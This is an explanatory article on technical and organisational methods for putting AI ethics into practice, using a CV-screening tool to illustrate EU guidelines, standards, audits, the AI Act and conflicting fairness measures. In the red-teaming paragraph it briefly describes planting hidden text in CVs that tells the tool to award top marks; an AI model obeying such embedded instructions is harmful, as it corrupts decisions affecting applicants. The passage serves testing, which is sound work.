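# Technical and Non-Technical Methods for Putting AI Ethics into Practice: Engineering, Organisation, Standards and Certification

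## The two kinds of method and where the division comes from

AI ethics is the study of how people should design, supply and use artificial intelligence. It has produced many principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, but a principle has no effect until someone builds it into a system or into the way an organisation works. The methods for doing this are either technical or organisational. Technical methods change or measure the AI system itself: its data, model, software, tests or monitoring. Organisational methods, which policy documents call "non-technical", change who makes decisions, or the procedures, training or rules behind those decisions. The division comes from guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2018 and 2019 for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union.

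For example, an employer has several thousand applicants for a few dozen posts and buys software to screen them. The software reads every CV, compares it with the job description and with records of past hiring, and gives each applicant a score. Recruiters see a ranked list and invite people from the top. The employer and the software company have both committed to fairness, but neither has decided which data the model may learn from, which groups' rejection rates to compare, or who may overrule the ranking.

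### Principles without instructions

Hundreds of ethics guidelines for AI had been published by October 2026, according to *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a paper on training practitioners. An engineer who accepts all of them may still not know how to design a fair system, and a manager who agrees that people should oversee the system still has to decide how, when and by whom. Respondents to a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris, cited in the same paper, had particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) points out that AI ethics frameworks rarely tell developers how to select data, align a model or monitor it after release.

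Principles can also conflict. AI ethics took its short lists of principles from medical ethics, where they help doctors reason about a case. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, objects that an engineer facing such a conflict may not know which principle takes precedence. For example, to find out whether the screening tool marks down disabled applicants, the company needs to know which applicants are disabled, but respect for their privacy is a reason not to ask.

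Publicising the principles more widely would probably not help much. Earlier research reviewed in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that awareness of the principles alone does not change what practitioners do. Practitioners also complain that the guidance is too abstract to act on, perhaps partly because its writers often had little input from commercial developers. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) attributes the problem to commercial incentives and voluntary guidelines. Organisations with commercial interests build modern AI systems, and developers in surveys report pressure to put performance and innovation first even when they understand the ethical side of their work. If that is right, clearer instructions would solve only part of the problem, because engineers may have no time to follow them. The same paper reports little evidence that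 framework documents have changed the design of AI systems, but it relies on a 2019 article by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, which is older than most of the systems now in use.

One leading AI developer, OpenAI, evidently does not describe its own work in the vocabulary of the guidelines. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found "ethics" or a related word in 16 of them (3.8%). The articles from 2024 used "safe" and its variants 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Word counts are weak evidence of how a company acts, since it can check its models for bias under the heading of safety.

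Some researchers doubt that "gap" is the right word for the relationship between principles and practice. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. The field is full of people already committed to a moral cause, but the interviewees still reached different judgements about what responsible work required, depending on their profession and institution. On this account, people work out what a principle means while they are choosing data and categories, rather than settling it beforehand. For example, some features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work, so a choice that looks like data handling determines who comes under suspicion. The screening tool raises a similar problem, because someone must decide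 whether past hires are a fair record of who was good at the job.

Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common this is, but the point about data still seems right. It is also relevant to the division of methods, because the ethical concerns that survived in these projects ended up in technical artefacts or governance arrangements.

### The 2019 guidelines and their two lists

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), with 52 members, to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The group issued a draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines bind nobody. They start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and why it decides as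 it does. From these the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, and there is a fallback plan for when it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and look after the quality of the data and access to it.
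- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can trace its decisions and get an explanation of them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and open to people with disabilities, and those it affects have a part in its design.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system is sustainable, and its benefits extend to future generations.
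- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress.

The group offered two lists of methods for meeting these requirements, which Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, summarises. Four of the five technical methods had already appeared in the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). "Architectures for trustworthy AI" means building rules into the system's structure, as procedures it must follow or limits it must not cross, with a separate process monitoring the limits. "Ethics and rule of law by design" means tying each abstract principle to a specific implementation decision from the start, on the model of privacy by design. Explanation methods try to establish why a system gave a particular output, which the group called an open challenge for neural networks. Testing and validation should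 begin early, continue after release and cover the whole system, including any ready-made model inside it. The fifth method, quality-of-service indicators, uses agreed measures of qualities such as reliability or security to give outsiders a baseline for judging how carefully developers built and tested a system.

The non-technical list has eight entries. The first is regulation, and codes of conduct are its voluntary counterpart, which an organisation writes or signs for itself. Standardisation sets common requirements, and in certification an outside party confirms that a system or organisation meets them. The group's examples of governance frameworks include a person in charge of ethical questions or an ethics board. Education is for developers and users, and also for people who did not buy the system but are affected by its decisions. Stakeholder participation brings employees, customers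 and others into the discussion, and diverse design teams bring different backgrounds into development.

The group called the methods complementary or alternative to one another, and wanted both kinds used throughout an AI system's lifecycle, from planning and data collection through building, testing and release to operation and retirement. Because the methods can be alternatives, an employer who cannot get an explanation from the screening model might have recruiters read every rejected CV instead. The group left the employer to judge whether that is good enough.

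A comparison with the draft shows how loosely the group sorted the methods. The group cut the draft's ten requirements to seven by merging related ones (robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and so on), even though it also added societal and environmental well-being. The draft's technical list contained "traceability and auditability" where the final list has quality-of-service indicators. In the final text, traceability belongs to the transparency requirement and auditability to accountability, so within four months a method for meeting the requirements had become part of the requirements themselves. The draft's seven non-technical methods did not include certification, although the passage on standardisation mentioned accreditation systems and gave the Fair Trade mark as an example. The group does not seem to have had a theory of the division. It sorted existing practices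 into two lists and added that the lists were incomplete.

SE-ML, a research project on software engineering for machine learning, found that the guidelines had the same fault people had found in principles, which is that they do not specify actions for the people who build AI systems. In response, it extracted 14 operational practices from the literature. The group that wrote the guidelines followed up in 2020 with an assessment list of questions for developers. The EU's later AI Act returned the group's seven requirements to a more abstract level. Recital 27, an explanatory passage in the law, describes them as seven "non-binding ethical principles".

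### Telling the two kinds apart

A method on neither list can be classed as technical if it changes or measures the AI system, and as organisational if it changes who decides or how they decide. Removing postcodes from the screening tool's training data is technical. So is calculating the tool's impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool puts forward 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. Requiring a particular manager to approve each new version of the tool is organisational, and so is training the recruiters who read its rankings.

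Many common methods combine technical and non-technical parts. Developers often record a model's purpose, data and measured performance in a short document called a model card. Wilfley and colleagues class model cards and bias audits as technical fixes, separate from internal processes such as review boards and from common standards. By the test above, only the measuring is technical. A rule that every version must have a card, and that a manager must read it before release, is organisational. Without such a rule, the card may well change nothing, since writing it does not change the model.

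A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, for instance by feeding the screening tool CVs with hidden text that instructs it to give top marks. The attack is a technical method because it measures the system. Red teaming also involves organisational matters: who sits on the team, whether a product manager can ignore its findings and who has to repair the faults. The AI HLEG mixed the two without comment when it called, in its technical passage on testing, for testers from as diverse a group as possible, which is a staffing matter.

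Human oversight is mainly an organisational method, because it settles who decides, but it also has a technical part. A recruiter who is supposed to check the ranking needs a screen that shows what the score is based on and a function for overriding it, as well as the time, training and permission to disagree. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples for the AI Act, describes a background-check system that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but in high-volume hiring an applicant labelled "high risk" may drop out before a caseworker opens the file. Review can also fail in this way when an employer leaves oversight entirely to the engineers, because recruiters may have an override button but no time to use it.

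### Standards, audits and certificates

A standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements or guidance for common use. The group counted standardisation as non-technical, although many standards contain technical tests. This makes sense because a software company that adopts a standard accepts a rule about how its people will work. When its engineers then run the tests in the document, they are using technical methods. Since a non-technical method can still require engineers, "organisational" is a less misleading word.

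Some standards concern an organisation's management system, meaning the documented policies, roles and procedures it uses to reach an objective and correct its own failures. A governance framework is broader and consists of the roles, rules and review steps that an organisation or state uses to direct AI and assign responsibility for it.

An audit is a systematic comparison of evidence with stated criteria. The software company can audit itself, or the employer buying its tool or an independent body can audit it. An applicant has much more reason to trust an independent audit, so the claim that a tool has passed an audit means little unless the auditor and the criteria are known.

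Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certification body is competent and impartial. Both are forms of conformity assessment, the general term for any demonstration that stated requirements are met, which also includes testing, inspection and audit. The value of a certificate depends as much on what it covers as on who issued it. A certificate for the software company's management system is evidence about the company's procedures, but it does not show that the screening tool ranks applicants fairly.

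### The screening tool under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, but its main duties concern high-risk systems and fall mainly on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk. The legal basis is *Annex III* of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, including systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses a system in its work. For CV-sorting software, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, though an employer that builds a tool for its own use is both. The rules for the high-risk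 systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline revised in October 2026.

Some of the general terms have a narrower meaning in the Act. Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A notified body is an independent assessor that an EU state has designated to check products under an EU law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. If the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

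Having a recruiter at the end of the process does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the example of a system that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces a list, such as the top five candidates. Recruiters can review and override its recommendations, but the system is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald interprets the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines the same way in its *Employment Spotlight*. A system may avoid the classification if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, and the Commission exempts software that only organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The tool in the example scores and ranks people, so this exemption does not apply. Until December 2027, its maker and the employer remain subject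 to existing laws, including data protection and anti-discrimination law.

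## Turning an ethical value into a requirement that can be checked

The company that makes the screening tool cannot test whether the tool is fair until it has decided what would count as unfair. It decides this through a series of increasingly specific choices. A value is a general ethical concern, such as fairness. A criterion states what would fulfil or violate the value, and an indicator is something observable that bears on the criterion. A threshold is the level the indicator has to reach. Evidence is the record that lets someone else confirm the result.

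| Link | A possible choice for the screening tool | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Legislators, or the company's leaders |
| Criterion | Qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of getting through | Ideally the leaders, after hearing lawyers and applicants; often whoever writes the test |
| Indicator | The gap between the shares of qualified women and qualified men whom the tool passes | Data scientists |
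| Threshold | At most five percentage points | Managers, a regulator or a standards committee |
| Evidence | Results for last year's applicants, with the data and code needed to repeat the calculation | The engineers who keep the records, and the auditor who decides whether they are enough |

Logic alone does not settle any of these choices. People who all accept fairness may still disagree about the criterion. An employer, for example, might think it fair to pass the best applicants whatever the effect on each group. The criterion in the table also depends on who counts as qualified. If "qualified" means "similar to the people we hired before", the data are easy to find, but the test will repeat any prejudice in those earlier decisions. If it means "would do the job well", the company has no data on how well the people it rejected would have done.

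### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

*From Principles to Practice* (AI Ethics Impact Group, 2020) proposes a model for making these choices openly. The German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group. The model, known as VCIO, has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Indicators are questions, and observables are the possible answers, graded from best to worst.

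One indicator for justice is whether anyone can start an assessment of bias and have a complaint processed. The best answer is yes, the next best is that only people who can prove they are personally affected can do so, and the worst is no. Another indicator is whether the developers ran simulations before release to find possible biases. Simulations designed for the specific use earn the best grade, and general robustness tests earn a lower one.

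The group insisted that people cannot deduce a lower level from a higher one and have to argue for their choice at each step. In its example of a lake, everybody wants good water quality, but residents who drink the water and people who fish in it have different criteria. The indicator, the phosphate level, makes this conflict visible because low phosphate is better for drinking water than for the fish. A chemist who sets the target level therefore favours either the residents or the people who fish.

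The group considered two ways to combine many answers into one grade from A to G. One was averaging, which lets a good answer make up for a bad one, and the other was setting minimum requirements, so that one bad answer caps the whole grade. The group recommended minimum requirements because it regarded every indicator as necessary. For example, checking the screening tool for bias achieves nothing if the company ignores the results. The group acknowledged that, under this rule, a company has little reason to improve one answer if another still holds its grade down.

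The grades describe a system regardless of its use, so the group added a separate scheme for deciding what grade a given use requires. The scheme sorts uses into five classes by how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decision. The classes range from uses that need no ethical requirements to uses for which nobody should employ an algorithmic system. The same recommendation software can fall into different classes. For example, the group placed personalised job advertisements above clothing advertisements and below access to medicines.

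The model leaves the most contested decisions open. Its tables are examples, and the group expected regulators, companies and other stakeholders to negotiate the real thresholds. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, revised the model in 2025. They inserted principles between values and criteria because a value describes a desirable state, whereas a principle sets out how to act. They tried the revised model on a robot that surveys radiological hazards and on face-swapping software, and argued that users must adapt the indicators to each context. A company can therefore reuse the model's structure but probably not its list of indicators.

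### The IEEE 7000 process

The AI Ethics Impact Group began with values taken from existing guidelines. A team following IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the international engineering association IEEE, instead begins by finding out which values matter to the people a particular system will affect. The international bodies ISO and IEC adopted the text in 2022, and the joint edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), divides the work into five processes.

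1. **Context exploration.** The team describes how the system will operate, where, and whom it will affect.
2. **Values elicitation and prioritisation.** Stakeholders identify values that the system could promote or harm, and the organisation ranks them.
3. **Ethical requirements definition.** The team converts the ranked values into requirements.
4. **Risk-based design.** Engineers look for threats to each requirement and design controls against them.
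5. **Transparency management.** The organisation shares information with stakeholders about how it has dealt with their concerns.

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the steps in detail. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler was a member. In the second process, the team and stakeholders answer three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy. The utilitarian question is which values the system would affect, for better or worse, if it were used at scale. The virtue ethics question is how the system would affect people's character in the long run. The duty ethics question is which personal maxims or priorities the team members think society must preserve. The standard encourages a fourth question if the local culture has another ethical tradition.

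For the screening tool, the first question would probably raise fairness and speed. The second might raise a concern that no list of AI principles contains, such as applicants learning to write for a machine instead of describing themselves honestly.

A specialist called a Value Lead runs these discussions and must keep participants from starting with a ready-made list of principles. Spiekermann and Winkler support this advice with a student exercise about a fashion shop that wanted to track the location of older customers indoors. Students who had read a list of principles named privacy as the most important issue. A control group without the list visited the shop and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and were less concerned about privacy if they did. The comparison is suggestive, but the control group also met the customers, so the lack of a list may not explain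 the whole difference.

The team then groups the answers into core values, each with the more specific qualities that stakeholders mentioned. Stakeholders rarely mention everything, so the team uses law and philosophy to fill the gaps. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups against seven criteria, including benefit to society, respect for people as more than a means, care for the environment and existing ethical guidelines. Another criterion is whether the organisation can commit to the priorities in its business mission. This gives the company considerable power over the result, although legal duties limit that power. In the shop, privacy might have to rank above helpfulness because of privacy law, regardless of what customers preferred.

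The next step is to write an "ethical value requirement", a statement specific enough to test. For the screening tool, one might be that a career break of up to two years changes an applicant's score by no more than two points out of 100. A threat to this requirement is that the model may have learned from past hires to mark down gaps in employment. Controls could include withholding employment dates from the model and testing it on pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. Some requirements are purely organisational. For example, the shop must hire enough staff to answer its help button, which is useless without them.

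A document called the Value Register uses reference numbers to link each control to its requirement and each requirement to its value. Years later, an auditor can use it to find out why the two-point limit exists, who accepted it and whether the tool has stayed within it.

There is little evidence that this works. Across three case studies, each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, management students found 54 values that the platform might violate and 63 that it might promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the process detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development does. These figures come from people closely involved with the standard, and they count the values and possible harms identified, not whether the finished system causes fewer harms.

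They also report difficulties in applying the standard. The telemedicine company had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the process changes 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. Business partners must also let their systems be examined, which is a serious obstacle for a company that builds its screening tool on another firm's language model. Use of the standard is voluntary, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* says the lack of enforcement limits how well the standard can address large-scale risks.

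### Question lists: ALTAI and the Fraunhofer catalogue

A company unwilling to redesign its development process can work through a list of questions instead. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published one, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020, after a trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. It covers the group's seven requirements, and users may leave out questions or add their own. The group advises users to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before starting the list.

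The questions on fairness follow the chain quite closely. Did the organisation consider other definitions of fairness before choosing its own? Did it consult the communities affected, such as older people or people with disabilities? Did it have a quantitative measure to test the definition? The list has no threshold, so the company can truthfully answer yes to all three even if its measurements show that the tool treats older applicants badly.

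The group suggested that a mixed team complete the list, with members such as designers, data scientists, purchasing staff, front-line users, lawyers and managers. Applicants are not among these examples, so they can be heard only through the consultation question. The group declined to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, object that self-assessment is subjective. They argue that guidelines cover all of trustworthiness but do not quantify it, while technical tools quantify only parts of it. They therefore represent ALTAI's requirements and their components as a network and score it with PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, and the related algorithm TrustRank. The calculation is repeatable, but someone still has to decide what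 goes into the network and which parts to connect, so the method probably moves the subjective judgement to an earlier step rather than removing it.

The assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, goes into more technical detail. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors collect test results, documents and operating data for each criterion and use them to argue that the system satisfies it.

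Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, applied the catalogue to software that recognises emotions in faces for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They rebuilt the original model, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with an accuracy of about 54%. The model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% that an even spread over the four emotions would give. Only technical testing revealed this serious weakness, because the existing documents reported only accuracy.

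The training images also had no information on race, sex or age, so nobody could test for fairness. The researchers used another program to estimate these characteristics, added images and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, but they did not assess the other four dimensions and noted that the exercise did not amount to compliance with the AI Act.

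Their results show how much a judgement of fairness depends on the threshold. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces and 62% for African-American faces, and the researchers called the largest racial gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.61%, against more than 68% for younger people. They did not correct this gap because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience, but they said that for other uses it would need fixing before certification. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but the people who built the model also decided which gaps were acceptable.

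### The screening tool in numbers

Suppose that 600 people apply through the screening tool. Group A has 400 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified, and group B has 200 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified. Assume everyone agrees on who is qualified, though in reality they might not. In both groups the tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
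|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Qualified and passed | 160 | 48 |
| Unqualified and passed | 20 | 14 |
| Total passed | 180 | 62 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines three fairness measures that apply here. Error rate balance requires the tool to reject the same share of qualified people in each group and to pass the same share of unqualified people. The tool satisfies this exactly. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. The tool fails this because it passes 45% of group A and 31% of group B, an impact ratio of 31/45, or 0.69. Predictive parity requires that, among those who pass, the same share be qualified in each group. The tool also fails this, because 89% of those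 who pass in group A are qualified, compared with 77% in group B.

The company could therefore truthfully report that its tool treats equally qualified people equally, even though a critic could correctly point out that group B's applicants are about a third less likely to get through.

In the United States, an impact ratio of 0.69 would be a warning sign under the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact, which is not the same as a finding of discrimination. According to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must carry out a validation study to show that the procedure relates to the job. The ratio is also unstable in small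 groups. If a tool passes five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.8, and rejecting one more woman lowers it to 0.6.

The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review. National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

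Employers would still face legal risk. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact, the disproportionate effect of a neutral-looking rule on a protected group, does not depend on the guidelines. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact. New York City's hiring law also uses the impact ratio.

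### Why the measures conflict

It might seem that a better tool would satisfy all three measures. In general it cannot, for a reason that Chouldechova expresses in one equation, given here in slightly different notation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- **p** is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, also called the base rate.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool passes.
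- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool passes.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of those passed who are qualified.

The equation comes from counting the people the tool passes. In a group of N applicants, it passes N × p × TPR qualified people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified people. Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those passed, which also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the equation. The result is 10% for both group A (1 × 0.125 × 0.8) and group B (0.429 × 0.292 × 0.8).

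Now suppose the company wants a pass to mean the same in both groups, so it aims for a PPV of 89% in group B while still passing 80% of the qualified applicants. Because the base rate is lower in group B, the false positive rate there has to fall to 4.3%, which means passing 6 unqualified applicants instead of 14. The false positive rates of the two groups would then no longer match, and an unqualified applicant from group A would be more than twice as likely to pass as one from group B. The selection rate for group B would also drop to 27%, and the impact ratio to 0.60.

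Aiming for equal selection rates causes a different problem. To pass 45% of group B, the tool would have to pass 90 people, but only 60 are qualified. At least 30 of those passed would be unqualified, so the PPV could not exceed 67%.

Error rate balance and statistical parity conflict when base rates differ. If the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, the difference between the selection rates equals the difference between the base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In this example, that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, in which case it is no better than random selection. The AI Ethics Impact Group overlooked this conflict. For bias in training data, the best answer in its justice table requires both demographic parity and "equality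 of odds", another name for error rate balance, so no useful tool can get the top grade when base rates differ.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both sides had calculated correctly, but they had chosen different measures. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that the tool satisfied predictive parity at the relevant cut-offs but had unequal error rates. Some imbalance was unavoidable because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

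Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give scores instead of a pass or fail. Their three conditions are that a given score corresponds to the same probability of being qualified in every group, that the average score of qualified people is the same in every group, and that the average score of unqualified people is too. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal across groups. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so an employer cannot avoid the conflict by replacing the tool with human recruiters.

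Neither result determines which measure the company should choose. A qualified applicant from group B may care most about having the same chance as a qualified applicant from group A, which favours error rate balance. A recruiter wants a pass to be equally reliable whoever receives it, which favours predictive parity. The case for statistical parity depends largely on why only 30% of group B counts as qualified. If the cause is unequal schooling, or a definition of "qualified" modelled on past employees from group A, error rate balance leaves that disadvantage uncorrected. Equal pass rates under statistical parity would offset it, but might require passing people who cannot do the job. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for equal rates, and hard to justify for predicting crime.

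She also calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Engineers have methods for correcting unfair results, but first someone must tell them which results are unfair. Choosing the measure is therefore an ethical decision, even though it is made during technical work. A data scientist who accepts the default measure in a software package makes that decision for the company and its applicants, perhaps without noticing. The company's leaders should make the decision openly, after consulting applicants, and record why they rejected the alternatives.

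### Requirements that do not reduce to a number

If a value counts only once someone can produce evidence for it, companies will probably audit what is easy to measure and neglect the rest. This tendency is already visible with the fairness measures. The impact ratio needs only the number of applicants and passes in each group. The true positive rate also requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, which is hard to know because the employer never saw them at work. An auditor with a small budget will therefore report the impact ratio, even if error rates matter more to the people concerned. Autischer and colleagues could not correct the poor results for older faces, partly because they lacked data. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the challenges for its own method.

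An auditor can check whether people followed a procedure or gave reasons, as well as measure the system's output. The objection is right about what tends to happen, but it considers only the measurement of output. The AI Ethics Impact Group's table for accountability includes whether there is an ombudsperson and whether the people who share responsibility know their duties, which an auditor can find out by asking them. In ALTAI, the question about alternative definitions of fairness becomes checkable if the company has to produce the minutes of the meeting where it chose a definition.

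A requirement to give reasons can be just as strict. The company might promise every rejected applicant a specific reason related to the job. An auditor could draw 50 rejections at random and check whether each applicant received a reason, whether it refers to a requirement in the job description, and whether the tool passed other people with the same shortcoming. The validation studies in the American guidelines work similarly, because a poor impact ratio obliges the employer to justify the test. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, puts the underlying question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

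The AI Ethics Impact Group warned that relying on procedural checks alone invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and it wanted requirements on the system as well. Meeting minutes do not prove that anyone listened. Written reasons are also easy to fake now that a language model can compose a plausible one for any rejection. If the stated reason is a missing qualification, the auditor should add that qualification to the CV, run it through the system again and see whether the score changes.

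## Engineering methods: changing, testing and monitoring the system

### Correcting unfair results

Once the company has chosen a fairness measure, its engineers can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field, uses the terms pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing for these three approaches.

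Reweighing is a common way to change the data. Engineers give each past applicant a weight, so that some records count for more when the model learns. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias correction, the weight is the frequency expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual frequency. Suppose the training data have the same make-up as the 600 applicants in the example. Overall, 260 of the 600 (43.3%) are qualified, so if qualification were unrelated to group, about 86.7 of the 200 people in group B would be qualified. The data contain only 60, so each of them gets a weight of 86.7/60, or 1.44. Each unqualified person in group B gets 0.81. In group A, the weights are 0.87 for qualified people and 1.13 for unqualified people. The weighted share of qualified people is then 43.3% in both groups, and the engineers have not changed anyone's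 label.

Reweighing works with any model that can take weights into account, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's decisions. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compared four pre-processing methods on three datasets, and reweighing improved group fairness on all three. This improvement was expected, because fairness was measured on the processed data, which reweighing balances by construction. Another of the methods produced ideal fairness figures but distorted the data so much that it might be unusable.

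Engineers can instead add a constraint to training, for example that the true positive rates of the two groups may differ by at most five percentage points. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) does this through a series of ordinary training runs that weight some mistakes more heavily than others. If the model rejects too many qualified people from group B, the next run gives that mistake more weight. The result has the lowest error on the training data that the constraint allows. However, it may choose at random among several models for each decision, so the same CV could pass one day and fail the next, which a company would find hard to explain to an applicant.

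Developers can change the decision thresholds without changing the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to calculate a threshold for each group from a sample that records people's scores, groups and true outcomes. The tool then needs only an applicant's score and group to make a decision. Separate thresholds are enough to equalise true positive rates, but equalising false positive rates as well may require making some decisions at random.

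The 2026 overview states that constraints typically give the best balance of accuracy and fairness. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets and found otherwise. They took the most accurate model, regardless of its fairness, and gave each group its own threshold. This matched or beat every pre-processing and in-processing method they tried, at every level of error rate balance. They argue that earlier comparisons credited fairness methods with gains that came from a better underlying model. Hardt co-invented the threshold method, but the experiment is large and the code is public. The main limitation is that the data were tables from census and medical spending surveys, so the results are weaker evidence about a model that reads CVs as text.

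Suppose the company lowers the threshold for group B until ten more people pass. Group B's selection rate rises from 31% to 36% and the impact ratio from 0.69 to 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. The effect on the other measures depends on who the ten people are.

| | Group A | Group B before | Ten more, all qualified | Ten more, four qualified | Ten more, none qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
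| Total passed | 180 | 62 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Impact ratio | | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 89% | 77% | 81% | 72% | 67% |

The tool satisfied error rate balance exactly before the change but fails it in all three cases afterwards. The share of qualified people among those passed also falls unless at least eight of the ten are qualified. That is unlikely, since only 12 of the 138 people in group B whom the tool had rejected were qualified.

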